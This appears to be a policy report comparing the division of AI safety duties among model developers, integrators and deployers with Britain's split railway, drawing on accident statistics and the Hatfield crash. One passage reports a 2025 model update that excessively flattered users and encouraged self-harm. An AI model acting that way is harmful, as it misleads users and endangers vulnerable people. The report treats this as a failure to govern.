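# Dividing safety duties between AI model developers and the companies that deploy their models: lessons from split railways

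## How AI models reach users, and how railways were split

The AI supply chain is the series of companies through which an AI model reaches its users. A developer trains a foundation model, which learns from very broad data and which other companies can adapt to many purposes. An integrator builds a product on that model. A deployer uses the product in its own work or offers it to customers. These are often three separate companies, and when the product does harm, the cause may be any one of them or the way their parts fit together. Someone therefore has to decide which company tests what, which one monitors for problems, and which one must act when problems occur.

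Railways faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when several countries took the track away from the organisations that ran the trains, a change called vertical separation. The accidents, statistics, inquiries and rule changes since then form a record of about three decades, much longer than the record for AI. How far the railway record applies to AI depends on how similar the two arrangements are.

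### From developer to user

In a hypothetical but ordinary arrangement, a pharmacy chain lets customers renew their regular medicines by typing to an assistant in its app. A software firm built the assistant on a large AI model and licenses it to the chain under the firm's own product name. An AI developer trained the model and runs it on servers it controls. Customers have 20,000 conversations a day with the assistant. The pharmacy chain is the deployer, the software firm is the integrator and the customers are the users.

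Each company can change different things. The developer sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Changes to the weights affect every product that runs on that version of the model, including the pharmacy assistant.

Fine-tuning, a further and smaller round of training on chosen examples, also changes the weights, and the developer and the downstream firm often do it together. According to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), the developer supplies the base model and the computers, while the downstream firm supplies its data and its knowledge of the trade. The paper's example is two firms that fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own legal data. Neither the developer nor the downstream firm fully controls the result, because each supplies only part of what goes into it.

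An integrator exerts much of its influence without training the model. The software firm in the pharmacy case has done no fine-tuning, but it has written standing instructions, a text that the model receives with every conversation and that customers do not see. These instructions limit the assistant to repeat prescriptions and direct it to pass questions about symptoms to a pharmacist. The firm has also connected two tools, software functions that the model can call to look up a customer's prescription record and to place a repeat order.

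The pharmacy chain sets the assistant's permissions. It lets the assistant open a logged-in customer's record and place a routine order without a pharmacist reading the conversation, though a pharmacist still checks the medicine before it leaves the shop. The chain also chooses what the assistant is used for, within the developer's and the software firm's terms. If it opened the assistant to patients just home from hospital, whose medicines have often changed, the danger would change even though the software stayed the same.

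Knowledge, like control, is divided among the parties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers know the limits and common failures of their models but not how anyone will use them. The firms in the middle customise the model for the settings where harm happens, though they are often smaller and less technically able than the developer. Those who use the product understand that use best but may never hear of weaknesses found further up the supply chain. The paper also includes the recipient, who is affected by the AI's action without having had any part in it. In the pharmacy case, that might be an elderly man whose daughter orders his tablets.

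Real supply chains are seldom this simple. Ian Brown's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, gives the example of a hospital that buys a tool to look for cancer in lung X-rays. The tool's maker has bought a voice-recognition model from another company, so the hospital depends on a supplier it may never have dealt with. Brown warns that companies that deal with customers may lack the power or access to fix every risk, so they need a way to report problems back up the chain.

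One company can also fill several roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research laboratory, supplies models to other firms and deploys its own chatbot. It is therefore easier to assign safety duties by role than by type of company. A developer that sells its own chatbot has both the developer's and the deployer's duties for that product, but only the developer's duties for the pharmacy assistant.

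### Hosted models and open weights

The division of duties depends more on how the developer releases the model than on almost anything else in the chain. A hosted model stays on servers that the developer controls, and products send requests to it over the internet. An open-weight model has weights that the public can download and run on other machines.

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, cut off a customer, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy.

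In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop offering that model, but it has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have.

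Repairs run into the same obstacle. The AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI jointly wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) for the most capable open-weight models. It notes that a fix works only where downstream companies choose to adopt it. It also cites research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. An integrator can thus weaken a protection without noticing, and the developer will not notice either.

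This applies to capable, well-known models too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones on prominent benchmarks.

Tse and colleagues concede, though, that a developer's view of how customers use its hosted model "remains narrow". In the pharmacy case, the developer's servers handle the text of each conversation, but that text doesn't show whether the right tablets reached the right person. Open-weight models can also be monitored, because whoever runs a copy can watch how it is used and switch it off. Many companies use these models through a hosting service instead of running the weights themselves. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a workshop in April 2024, points out that such a service can have monitoring powers much like those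 of a company running its own application.

### A warning about the word "provider"

The word "provider" can be ambiguous in European documents because the EU's AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence, uses it for companies at two different points in the chain. The definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page covers anyone who develops a general-purpose AI model, the Act's term for roughly what others call a foundation model. It also covers anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name or trademark.

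In the pharmacy case, the developer is therefore the provider of a model, and the software firm is the provider of a system. The pharmacy chain is a deployer, which in the Act means an organisation using an AI system under its authority. If the chain had commissioned the assistant and put its own brand on it, it might well have become a provider too. The Act gives model providers and system providers different duties, so a sentence that begins "providers must" is unclear unless it specifies which kind.

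Reed and colleagues call the Act's vocabulary unhelpful and choose their own. They use "deployer" for the firm in the middle and "user" for the organisation that puts the product to work. Those terms are reasonable, but their "deployer" is what this report calls an integrator. Usage varies just as much in contracts and policy papers, so it is safer to judge a company's role by what it can change than by its label.

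### How Britain divided its railway

Until 1994 a single state-owned body, British Rail, ran the track, signals, stations and trains of Great Britain's main-line railway. From April of that year the government divided it into about 100 organisations and began to privatise them (Evans, 2007, *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*). Ministers hoped that competition and private management would bring better service at lower cost. They also hurried, because the government expected to lose the next election and wanted to finish the sale before then, according to *The Restructuring and Privatisation of British Rail* (Pollitt and Smith, 2001).

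The main split was between track and trains. In 1994 a new company, Railtrack, took over most of the fixed infrastructure and became the infrastructure manager, the body that owns or runs the track and signals. The government sold Railtrack by public offer in 1996. Twenty-five train operators won franchises to run passenger services and paid Railtrack for access to track and stations. They owned very few trains. Three leasing companies had taken over British Rail's locomotives and carriages and rented them out.

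The track side was divided further, with seven companies maintaining the infrastructure for Railtrack and another six renewing the track. In 1997, an ordinary journey might involve a driver employed by one company, a train owned by a second, and track owned by a third, maintained by a fourth and renewed by a fifth. The state's role was also divided. One office regulated Railtrack, another awarded the franchises and paid the subsidies, and the Health and Safety Executive, the general regulator of safety at work, regulated railway safety.

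The government put Railtrack into administration, a form of insolvency, in October 2001, and a not-for-profit successor, Network Rail, took over the following year. Britain is now putting track and trains back together. The DfT Operator's *Rolling stock and infrastructure strategy* (September 2026), a government paper, sets out how a new body, Great British Railways, will plan passenger trains, infrastructure, depots and maintenance as one system. Parliament was still considering the Railways Bill in early October, according to the Association of British Commuters, a campaign group, in *The Railways Bill must secure public ownership of rolling stock* (2026).

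Britain's split was extreme. EU law requires much less separation, as Macário, Montero and dell'Olio (2025) explain in *Vertical Separation in Railways*. Directive 2012/34, the main statute, always requires separate accounts for track and trains. A country may keep both as divisions of one company if an independent body sets the track charges and allocates the timetable slots. Otherwise, track and trains must belong to legally separate companies, though these may share an owner. In Germany, France and Italy, a holding company owns both. Among other safeguards, the directive bars anyone from sitting on the management boards of the track company and a train company at the same time, and bars track executives from earning bonuses that depend on a particular train company's results.

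These safeguards are meant to stop the track company from favouring its sister company's trains over a rival's. Most of the thinking behind separation was also about fair competition, so safety had to fit into a structure that governments had chosen for other reasons. In AI, too, the split between developer and deployer arose for reasons other than preventing accidents, largely the enormous cost of training and running large models.

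An AI developer that sells its own chatbot and also supplies the model to rival products looks more like the German railway, with its holding company, than the British one.

### The risks of splitting a railway

Railway safety rests on elaborate controls, because heavy trains run fast and take a long way to stop. Over many decades those controls had grown into the structure of the organisations themselves, so that breaking up the organisation might break the controls. The OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), which Andrew Evans of Imperial College London wrote for the International Transport Forum, opens with five ways in which restructuring might damage safety:

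1. Separating track from train operation might leave the new safety responsibilities ill-defined or uncoordinated.
2. Safety-critical information might weaken as it crossed from one organisation to another.
3. New companies with little experience of running a safe railway might be more dangerous than the old ones.
4. Working practices were likely to change.
5. Private operators might spend less on safety in order to raise their profits.

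These were possible risks, and Evans went on to report no evidence that restructuring as carried out had made railways less safe. Some of the five apply to AI better than others. Ill-defined duties and lost information result from the division itself, whoever owns the companies, and both are easy to imagine in the pharmacy case. For example, the software firm may assume that the developer has tested the model on drug names, while the developer assumes that anyone building a pharmacy product will do so. Inexperience applies to both sides, since the pharmacy knows little about AI and the developer knows little about dispensing. The worry about private operators applies less well, because it rests on comparing a public railway with the private one that replaced it, and commercial AI has had no such period of public ownership.

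Evans also listed an economic danger that could affect safety. Established operators might protect their markets by calling newcomers unsafe or by withholding information the newcomers needed to be safe. An AI developer that competes with its own customers has the same incentive.

### Matching the roles

| Railway role | Nearest AI role | In the pharmacy example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure manager (Railtrack) | Developer | The company that trains and hosts the model |
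| Train leasing company | Integrator | The software firm |
| Train operator | Deployer | The pharmacy chain |
| Maintenance and renewal contractors | The developer's suppliers | Firms that sell it computing or data |
| Passenger | User | The customer renewing a prescription |

The comparison in the integrator's row is the weakest. A leasing company owns the train and hands it over more or less as built, whereas the software firm decides much of how the assistant behaves. For some purposes, it is better to compare the train operator to the integrator and the deployer together.

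The comparison between the developer and the track company works well as long as the developer hosts the model. The developer can then refuse a request or cut off a customer, much as a signaller can hold a train at a red light. But a train operator cannot move its service to another company's track, while the software firm could move its assistant to a rival model with some rebuilding and testing. Track also changes slowly and visibly, whereas a developer can replace a model version overnight, so that all 20,000 of the next day's conversations run on the new one.

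The comparison largely fails for open-weight models. Railtrack could always close a line, but a developer that has released its weights has no direct control over the copies that operators run.

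## Whether railways became less safe after they were split

British accident records go back well before the railway was split in 1994, so researchers can check whether fears about the split came true. The records show no sign that the railway became more dangerous, but fatal train crashes were already so rare that a substantial increase could have looked like chance.

### British Rail's trend as the yardstick

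In the main study, *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, Andrew Evans analysed almost all fatal railway accidents from 1967 to 2003 and the most important non-fatal train accidents. He compared the privatised railway's safety record with the one British Rail would have had if it had kept improving at its earlier pace. British Rail had been growing safer for decades, so a simple comparison of the years before and after 1994 would have favoured the privatised railway.

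For each type of accident, he fitted a curve to the British Rail years and extended it beyond 1994. Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, gives such curves in this form:

average accidents in year t = a × k × e^(bt)

Here k is the total distance trains ran that year, in train-kilometres, a sets the general level, and b is the yearly rate of change. If b is −0.05, accidents per train-kilometre fall by about 5% a year. The formula uses the passing of time to represent all improvements in signals, trains and management together. The method also assumes that accidents happen independently and at random around this average.

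The extended curve gives the number of accidents to expect from a British Rail that had carried on. Evans compared it with the nine or ten years after privatisation:

| Type of accident | British Rail's yearly trend | Expected after the split | Actual | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns | −5.0% | 10.8 | 9 | −1.8 (5.0) |
| Fatal accidents to individuals, such as a person struck by a train | −3.6% | 319 | 209 | −110 (26) |
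| Fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles | −1.5% | 43.5 | 28 | −15.5 (11.4) |
| Significant train accidents, mostly non-fatal | −4.3% | 1,146 | 915 | −231 (55) |

All four counts were below the yardstick. The standard error measures how much a difference could vary because of chance and uncertainty about the curve. A difference has to be about twice its standard error before chance is an unlikely explanation, and only the differences for accidents to individuals and significant train accidents were that large. Evans did not attribute either improvement to privatisation, because other causes could have produced them.

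One measure was worse than expected. Collisions, derailments and overruns killed 59 people, compared with an expected 39.6. Evans calculated the expected figure by multiplying 10.8 accidents by British Rail's average of about 3.7 deaths per accident. One collision, at Ladbroke Grove in 1999, killed 31 of the 59, and the excess is well within its standard error of 28.9.

The number of accidents is a steadier guide to railway safety than the number of deaths, which often swings widely because one crash can kill many people. According to Eurostat's *Railway safety statistics in the EU* (2025), accidents killed 97 railway passengers across the EU in 2013, 79 of them in one crash at Santiago de Compostela. In 2024 the total was 16.

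### How much harm nine accidents could hide

Nine fatal train accidents in ten years are very few to judge a reform by. The standard error of 5.0 reflects both chance, which alone could easily have moved the actual count by three, and an uncertainty of about four in the count expected from extending British Rail's curve. The range within two standard errors of the difference runs from about 12 fewer accidents than expected to about 8 more.

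Eight extra accidents would have been a serious deterioration when only 10.8 were expected. At 3.7 deaths each, they would have killed about 30 people. Evans's figures do not rule out that the split did this much harm. The difference would have been statistically significant only if the privatised railway had had at least 21 fatal train accidents, nearly twice the expected number.

In his 2013 review, Evans calls the results strong evidence against the idea that privatisation made safety worse. He is right about accidents to individuals, since even the unfavourable end of the range is 58 fewer than expected, but "strong" overstates the evidence on fatal train crashes.

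If separating track from trains makes railways less safe, the effect should also be greatest for crashes, because a collision or derailment often depends on how the rails, signals, train and driver work together. Many accidents to individuals have less to do with the separation. Some involve track workers, whose safety does depend on coordination with train operators, but others involve people falling while boarding.

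The 915 significant train accidents, which include many collisions and derailments that killed nobody, help to fill the gap. Their number was 20% below the yardstick, which is probably the best evidence in the study that the split did not badly weaken control of the trains. But the count includes metros, which were never part of British Rail, and less serious accidents are more likely to go unrecorded or to be redefined over the years.

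### Wolmar's case from the crashes

In *Broken Rails* (2001), the British railway journalist Christian Wolmar traced the decisions that led to the Ladbroke Grove crash and the 2000 derailment at Hatfield, and argued that neither would have happened under British Rail. He believed that Railtrack had given too much weight to its commercial managers and too little to those concerned with safety.

The split had also introduced penalties for repairs that disrupted trains. According to an article for the Evatt Foundation, an Australian research body, Railtrack had to pay train operators when track work cancelled or delayed their trains, and it paid more if weekend work ran into a weekday morning. It would then try to recover the money from the maintenance contractor, which gave the contractor a reason to rush.

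Evans accepted that Wolmar's argument about these crashes was plausible, though nobody could prove it. But he replied, and repeats in his report for the OECD, that it doesn't settle whether the railway as a whole became more dangerous, because other accidents might have happened instead if British Rail had survived. Prevented accidents leave no trace, so accounts of particular crashes tend to make any reform look harmful.

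Wolmar dismissed Evans's work as "hypothetical", according to the economic historian Timothy Leunig, who reviewed Wolmar's later book *On the Wrong Line* in *A whistle stop tour of polemic* (Times Higher Education, 2006). Evans's benchmark is hypothetical, but so is the claim that British Rail would have avoided Hatfield, because both depend on how British Rail would have performed had it continued.

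Leunig, who disliked Wolmar's book, argued against it using a figure drawn from Evans that 15 fewer people a year had died than expected since the separation. In the published results the gain is nearer 13 a year, and almost all of it comes from accidents to individuals. The extra deaths in train crashes roughly equal the lives saved in collisions with road vehicles. The overall gain is good news about the railway, but it is a poor answer to Wolmar because his argument was about train crashes.

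Evans and Wolmar could both be right. If the split caused both of Wolmar's crashes and prevented none, there would have been seven fatal train accidents without it instead of nine, a difference too small for Evans's method to detect. Only a close study of the crashes could reveal such an effect. Formal risk calculations may miss it too. *The UK rail industry 1993-2000*, a 2002 thesis, concluded that techniques such as cost-benefit analysis had proved inadequate in the privatised industry because of institutional and organisational failings.

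### Studies of other reforms

Several studies from other countries also found no harm from railway reform, but the reforms were different. Evans applied the same method to Japan, which privatised its national railway in 1987, and counted 331 train accidents from 1987 to 2006, against 452 expected. The difference of 121 has a standard error of 70, so it is not statistically significant. Leaving out the very safe high-speed lines did not change the conclusion. However, the OECD report lists only Australia, the EU and Great Britain as places that separated track from trains, so the Japanese result is evidence about private ownership, not separation.

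American railways were private all along. Between 1970 and 1980 the government strengthened the federal safety regulator, paid for better level crossings and gave the railways more freedom to set prices and choose their traffic. Savage (2003) studied the years 1960 to 2002 and found that safety had worsened in the 1960s. Railways short of money had neglected their track while freight cars grew heavier, and broken rails caused more derailments. After deregulation the railways could afford repairs, and the regulator made sure they carried them out. Clarke and Loeb (2005) modelled deaths among trespassers, level crossing users, and passengers and staff between 1976 and 1992. They too found no sign that deregulation had increased deaths, and suspected that higher profits had prevented some.

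The American evidence is useful on money and enforcement, but it is almost no help in judging whether two companies can safely share control of a railway, because the Americans had not divided theirs.

Australia and the EU separated track from trains, but they lack consistent records from before the split. The Australian states have shared common definitions only since 2001. European figures in the OECD report begin in 2004, and Eurostat considers national accident counts comparable only from 2010. Comparing countries with each other doesn't solve the problem, because they define accidents differently and run different kinds of railway. For example, from 2002 to 2006, passenger trains accounted for 12% of train-kilometres in the United States and 89% in Great Britain.

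Britain's is the only split railway with a usable accident record from before the split. But within a few years, the government separated the track from the trains, sold both and handed maintenance to contractors, so nobody can isolate the effect of the separation from accident totals.

Economists have compared fully separated railways with those under a holding company, but mainly on cost. *The cost effects of investment coordination in rail* describes earlier work that linked higher costs on busy lines to the effort of coordinating track and train companies, including keeping a crowded timetable safe. Cost data cannot show whether railways that spend too little on this coordination have more accidents.

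Two wider reviews are less independent of Evans's work than they first appear. Elvik (2006), in *Economic deregulation and transport safety*, reviewed 25 studies of transport deregulation and concluded that it did not appear to have harmed safety. Only two of the studies, Savage's and an early version of Evans's, concerned railways. Elvik warned that the statistical association between deregulation and improved railway safety did not prove that deregulation had caused the improvement.

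Egan and colleagues (2007) searched for research on privatisation and health or safety in any industry in OECD countries since 1945. They kept 11 studies from more than 13,000 titles. Only one was about railways, and it was again by Evans. They found no robust evidence that privatisation had raised injury rates, though the strongest study did find more stress-related illness among employees after a privatisation that cut jobs. They wrote that much of the public debate had been "conducted in an empirical void". Both reviews' evidence on split railways therefore comes from the same British accidents as Evans's own paper.

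### Other changes after 1994

Even if the trend is a fair basis for comparison, other things changed besides the split. The Train Protection and Warning System, which can brake a train automatically when the driver misses a red signal, came into use after the Ladbroke Grove crash. Until the end of the 1990s, missed red signals had caused about four fatal accidents a decade. It is unclear whether British Rail would have installed a similar system if it had not been split.

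Later data make it possible to exclude the effect of this change. Evans (2020), in *Fatal train accidents on Britain's main line railways*, sorts the accidents by whether automatic train protection could have prevented them. Britain had 42 accidents of the kind it could not have prevented between 1967 and 1991. There were only three between 1997 and 2019, although trains ran further in that period, so the new equipment cannot explain the fall.

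Evans also found no fatal collisions, derailments or overruns from 2008 to 2019. On a rough calculation from his figures, British Rail's old trend would have produced about eight such accidents between 2007 and 2019, but there was one. Track and trains remained in separate organisations throughout, so it is hard to believe that separation did large and lasting harm, although its effect in the first decade remains uncertain. This doesn't show that separation helped, and a trend extended so far is a poor guide.

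Stronger regulation is harder to rule out as an explanation for the favourable results. The safety regulator took on more inspectors around the time of privatisation. In an OECD report, Evans found that governments elsewhere generally kept their safety rules and enforcement when they deregulated transport, and sometimes strengthened them. The results therefore reflect the combination of reform and regulation. No study examined a railway that divided its operations and left safety to the companies' own arrangements.

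The new companies had also inherited British Rail's trains and many of its staff. If separation means that knowledge one organisation used to hold is slowly lost, the damage might take more than a decade to appear.

### Recent accident figures

Britain's railways still have a good safety record. In the year to March 2025, 14 passengers or members of the public, excluding trespassers and suicides, died in accidents on all British railways, 11 of them on the main line, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Rail safety* (2025). According to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), the railway is safer by virtually all significant measures than when the branch began work in 2005.

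On 19 June 2026, four days before that report appeared, a train ran into the back of another at Elstow, near Bedford. Vibe 107.6, a local radio station, reported that the collision killed the driver, Shaun Burton, and injured 162 people. Burton's train had passed a red signal. In their first statement, investigators could not yet say what warning the cab equipment had given. One company ran both trains, and nothing published in the first weeks attributed the collision to the split between track and train operation.

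The regulator's annual safety review followed in July. In *Rail industry must maintain safety standards through reform, says ORR* (Office of Rail and Road, 2026), the chief inspector warned that the coming reunion of track and trains must not "blur who is responsible" for safety. The same warning would have applied to the 1994 split, because any reorganisation can make responsibilities less clear.

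The regulator also said that trains had been taking junctions on the East Coast Main Line too fast. Thirty-two years after the split, track and train companies had made some progress on jointly assessing the risk at these junctions, but had much more to do.

Across the EU, Eurostat counted 1,507 significant railway accidents in 2024, 32% fewer than in 2010, and deaths fell from 1,245 to 750. About 98% of those deaths happened at level crossings or when moving trains hit people, mostly trespassers. The totals therefore depend far more on fences and crossings than on how well track and train companies work together. Between 2021 and 2024, as traffic recovered from the pandemic, train collisions rose by 53% and derailments fell by 21%.

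The longer-term record is better. Evans (2022), in *Rail Safety*, found that Europe's rate of fatal train accidents per train-kilometre fell by 5.4% a year between 1990 and 2017. Many European countries reorganised their railways during those years, so the fall is reassuring about European reform in general. But some countries reorganised much more thoroughly than others, and the Europe-wide rate cannot show which structure is safest.

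### Limits of the comparison with AI

Nobody could repeat Evans's study for AI. He used 27 years of British Rail data to estimate how safe the railway would have been if it had not been split. Companies have been building products on other firms' models for most of the short time that foundation models have been sold, so there is no comparable earlier period from which to extrapolate.

A possible substitute is to compare a developer's own chatbot with other companies' products that run on the same model. But a general chatbot and the pharmacy assistant do different work for different people, and their owners may record problems differently. Differences of that kind spoil comparisons between national railways.

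AI also lacks an agreed measure of exposure, meaning the amount of activity that could lead to an accident. Railways use train-kilometres. According to *Railway safety indicators 2024*, published by the international railway association UIC, 33 networks around the world recorded 1,660 significant accidents in 2020 and 2,018 in 2024. Unusually few people travelled in 2020, so the rise alone does not show that railways became less safe. UIC calculates its safety indicators by dividing accidents by train-kilometres, which accounts for such changes in traffic.

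The obvious ways to measure an AI accident rate are per user, per conversation and per completed task, and they can give opposite results. If the pharmacy assistant's harmful errors double in a year while the number of conversations stays the same and the number of orders triples, the error rate doubles per conversation but falls by a third per order. Orders are probably the better measure for this product, but neither measure would mean much for an AI agent that works alone for hours on one instruction. A deployer can choose a sensible measure for its own product, but an industry-wide accident rate would need one that suits every product.

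Accidents involving AI products would be even harder to count. Britain's privatised railway had 25 passenger franchises, all known to the authorities, and a fatal crash is almost impossible to miss. Thousands of companies deploy AI products, generally without a licence, and no authority has a full list of them. If the pharmacy assistant orders the wrong strength of tablet and the pharmacist misses it, the customer may fall ill weeks later without anyone connecting the illness to the assistant. A low count might therefore be due to either a safe product or poor records.

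Evans's trend also made sense because much of the track and many of the trains from 1993 were still in use in 1995. But once a developer replaces the model behind the pharmacy assistant, the previous year's record is for a product that no longer exists. Ten years of railway operation produced only nine fatal train accidents to analyse, and few AI products will run unchanged for long enough to have even that many serious incidents.

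Deliberate misuse creates a different difficulty. Railways do suffer malicious acts, such as objects left on the line, but most fatal train accidents come from mistakes or equipment failures, so it is reasonable to treat them as random and independent. People who misuse AI choose their moment, learn from failed attempts and share what works. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards may work the same day in hundreds of products built on it. Harm would then come in clusters, and a year with few incidents would be little help in predicting the next.

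Accidental failures can also cluster, because one faulty update reaches every product that uses the new version. The worst train accident in Evans's data from 1967 to 2019 killed 49 people. Nobody has a comparable record for estimating the worst harm a widely shared AI model could cause.

Railway inquiries offer more useful lessons for AI than railway statistics do, because their findings don't depend on a long trend or an agreed measure of distance. An inquiry might find, for example, that one company knew of a defect while another had the power to stop the trains. A developer and a deployer can check whether they have divided knowledge and power in the same way.

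## Listing the hazards and finding who can see and fix each

That check starts with a list of hazards, the things about a product that could hurt someone. The list comes before any division of duties, because it makes little sense to give a company a duty over a danger that it can neither see nor affect. Each hazard needs four answers:

1. Who will see it first?
2. Who can remove it?
3. Who can only reduce it?
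4. Who bears the harm?

Removing a hazard ends the danger, as replacing a cracked rail does, while reducing it makes harm less likely or less severe, as slowing the trains does. The ability to see, remove or reduce a hazard often lies with different organisations. Problems arise when one organisation sees a hazard it cannot remove and the organisation that could remove it doesn't act, as happened on the British railway in 2000 at Hatfield, north of London.

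### The rail at Hatfield

On 17 October 2000 a Great North Eastern Railway (GNER) express from London to Leeds was rounding a curve at about 115 mph, the permitted speed, when a rail shattered beneath it. The derailment killed four passengers and injured more than 70 people.

The Health and Safety Executive and the British Transport Police investigated together, overseen by a board with independent members. The Health and Safety Commission's *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* (2002) gives the board's explanation of the direct cause. Somebody had already identified the rail as being in poor condition. It needed to be replaced or put under a temporary speed limit, but neither was done.

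The rail had rolling contact fatigue, which is cracking caused by wheels repeatedly pressing and pulling on the steel. Bob Hazell explains in the magazine *Rail Engineer* that the cracks start at the surface at a shallow angle and can later turn downwards, where they grow faster. They also form close together, so a badly affected rail may shatter instead of breaking cleanly in two. When they start at the rail's inner top edge, engineers call them gauge corner cracking.

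Balfour Beatty Rail Maintenance inspected and maintained this stretch to Railtrack's standards, under a seven-year contract worth £368 million. Other contractors renewed worn-out track. A month after the crash, an MP asked which subcontractors were responsible for the track at Hatfield. The minister replied that the government held no central information on Balfour Beatty's subcontractors (Hansard, 2000).

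Much of the public account of the months before the crash comes from the prosecution's case at the later trial, which the defendants disputed. According to the trade magazine Railway Gazette, the prosecution said the need to replace the rail had been clear for 21 months. Railway 200's *Railtrack errors to the Network Rail era* puts the discovery at 11 months before the crash. New rail arrived in April 2000 but lay unfitted beside the track for six months because of a dispute over possessions, the periods when trains stop running so that crews can work on the line.

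Railtrack's head office knew about this kind of cracking. Its head of track, David Ventry, had sent out an urgent letter about it after an earlier broken rail on the same main line. The prosecution alleged that Balfour Beatty's civil engineer did nothing about the recommendations. It said that if he had applied them, there would have been a 20 mph limit and a new rail within 36 hours, The Independent reported from the court.

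By June 2000 there were about 200 faults in the first 43 miles out of King's Cross. The Independent's *Hatfield rail fault 'known for 21 months'* reports the prosecution's claim that a manager from each company met and agreed to restart the time limits on the overdue repairs, so that the remaining faults were no longer recorded as late.

The inspections were poor too. Tony Bingham, a barrister writing about the sentencing in the trade magazine Building, reports that Balfour Beatty's staff walked the track weekly to look for defects, and that one inspector admitted the exercise was useless. A manager's special inspection, due every eight weeks, had slipped to five and a half months. Ultrasonic tests, which use sound to find cracks inside the steel, indicated danger, but the people who received the results weren't trained to understand them.

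Railtrack was supposed to check this work. Its quality standards manager for the area told investigators, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety", although the job description had asked for excellent knowledge of both.

Knowledge and power had therefore come apart in several places:

- Balfour Beatty's inspectors were closest to the rail, but a lasting repair needed new rail and a closure of the line.
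- Railtrack could arrange closures and had experts who understood the cracking, but the local staff who checked the contractor could not judge its work.
- GNER's drivers could have slowed down at the curve, but only if somebody had told them to.
- The passengers bore the harm and had no way to know about the rail.

A speed limit would not have required new rail or an agreement about closing the line. The board recommended that Railtrack specify who was responsible for imposing speed limits on badly deteriorated track, which suggests that this had not been clear enough. It also told contractors to make sure they acted on reports of defects, for example by imposing speed limits themselves. When two companies are both able to take a simple precaution, each may assume that the other will take it.

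### The cost of not knowing where the cracks were

On the night of the crash, engineers at Railtrack and its contractors searched their separate records for similar cracking. Hazell writes that there was no national database of rail defects and that the companies counted defects differently. Some recorded individual cracks, while others recorded clusters or the length of track affected. Inspections in the following weeks found far more cracking than the records had shown.

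Railtrack could not tell which other rails might shatter, so it slowed trains all over the country. Nearly 700 km of track had speed restrictions on 23 November 2000. On 5 January 2001, 402 km was still restricted, at 421 places, although contractors had relaid about 440 km of rail by the middle of that month (Railway Gazette). In late June, 118 restrictions remained, a minister told Parliament (Hansard (2001)).

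Greg Morse's *The importance of Corporate Memory in accident investigation* puts Railtrack's compensation and other costs from Hatfield at £733 million. The company was in administration within a year. Replacing one rail and closing the line for a night would have cost very little by comparison. Railtrack spent most of the money because it didn't know the condition of the rest of its network, and good shared records would have saved a large part of it.

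Prosecutors charged Balfour Beatty, Network Rail (Railtrack's successor) and five managers, three from Railtrack and two from Balfour Beatty. The trial began in January 2005. In July the judge threw out the manslaughter charges, and Balfour Beatty then pleaded guilty to breaking health and safety law. In September the jury convicted Network Rail of a health and safety offence but acquitted all five managers.

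Railtrack argued that it had warned Balfour Beatty to step up its checks, and that it had no obligation to scrutinise an independent contractor's maintenance in detail a second time (Clarke (2005), in *Rail bosses cleared over Hatfield crash*). It was still convicted. The judge fined Balfour Beatty £10 million and Network Rail £3.5 million. The Court of Appeal later cut Balfour Beatty's fine to £7.5 million because the gap between the two fines was too wide (Taylor (2006), in *Company's rail crash fine reduced to £7.5m*).

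Railway Gazette thought the jury had accepted the managers' argument that the structure created at privatisation was seriously flawed and that no individual could be personally responsible. English juries give no reasons, so this is an interpretation, but it fits the verdicts.

### Where the wheel meets the rail

Most of the harm described so far came from the split between Railtrack and its contractors, all of them track companies, and little from the split between track and trains. But track and trains together caused the cracking.

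In *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash*, Roger Kemp argues that the official inquiry concentrated on maintenance and said little about how ordinary train traffic had cracked the rails. He lists the conditions that cause rolling contact fatigue: a susceptible steel, high pressure where the wheel touches the rail, and strong forces along the rail's surface. Different organisations influenced each condition, usually for sensible reasons unrelated to cracking.

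Suspension is an example. On a curve, a train's axles tend to turn to point towards the centre of the curve. A stiff suspension holds them nearly parallel, so the wheels drag along the rail. Designers had made suspensions stiffer so that trains would run steadily at higher speeds. The type of coach in the Hatfield train had a relevant stiffness of 41 meganewton-metres per radian, compared with 17 for the previous type. The load on each axle had risen by 15%. The new trains also had one locomotive in place of two power cars, and it could pull more than twice as hard as either of them.

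The track had changed as well. Hazell notes that Railtrack had made a harder-wearing rail almost standard for renewals without fully understanding that cracks grew faster in it. Railtrack had also cut back on grinding, which removes the damaged surface. Older trains had accidentally removed some of this damage, because their wheels wore away tiny cracks before they could grow. Operators were replacing those trains with ones designed to be gentle on the track.

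Lubricators on the track or the train apply grease to reduce wear on curves, but privatisation left it unclear whether the train operator or the track owner had to maintain them. After the crash, it emerged that a large proportion did not work.

Cracks could form without anyone being careless, even if a train designer met every item in the specification and a track engineer chose a rail that lasted longer. This is an interface hazard, which arises from how two companies' parts or decisions combine and which neither company controls alone.

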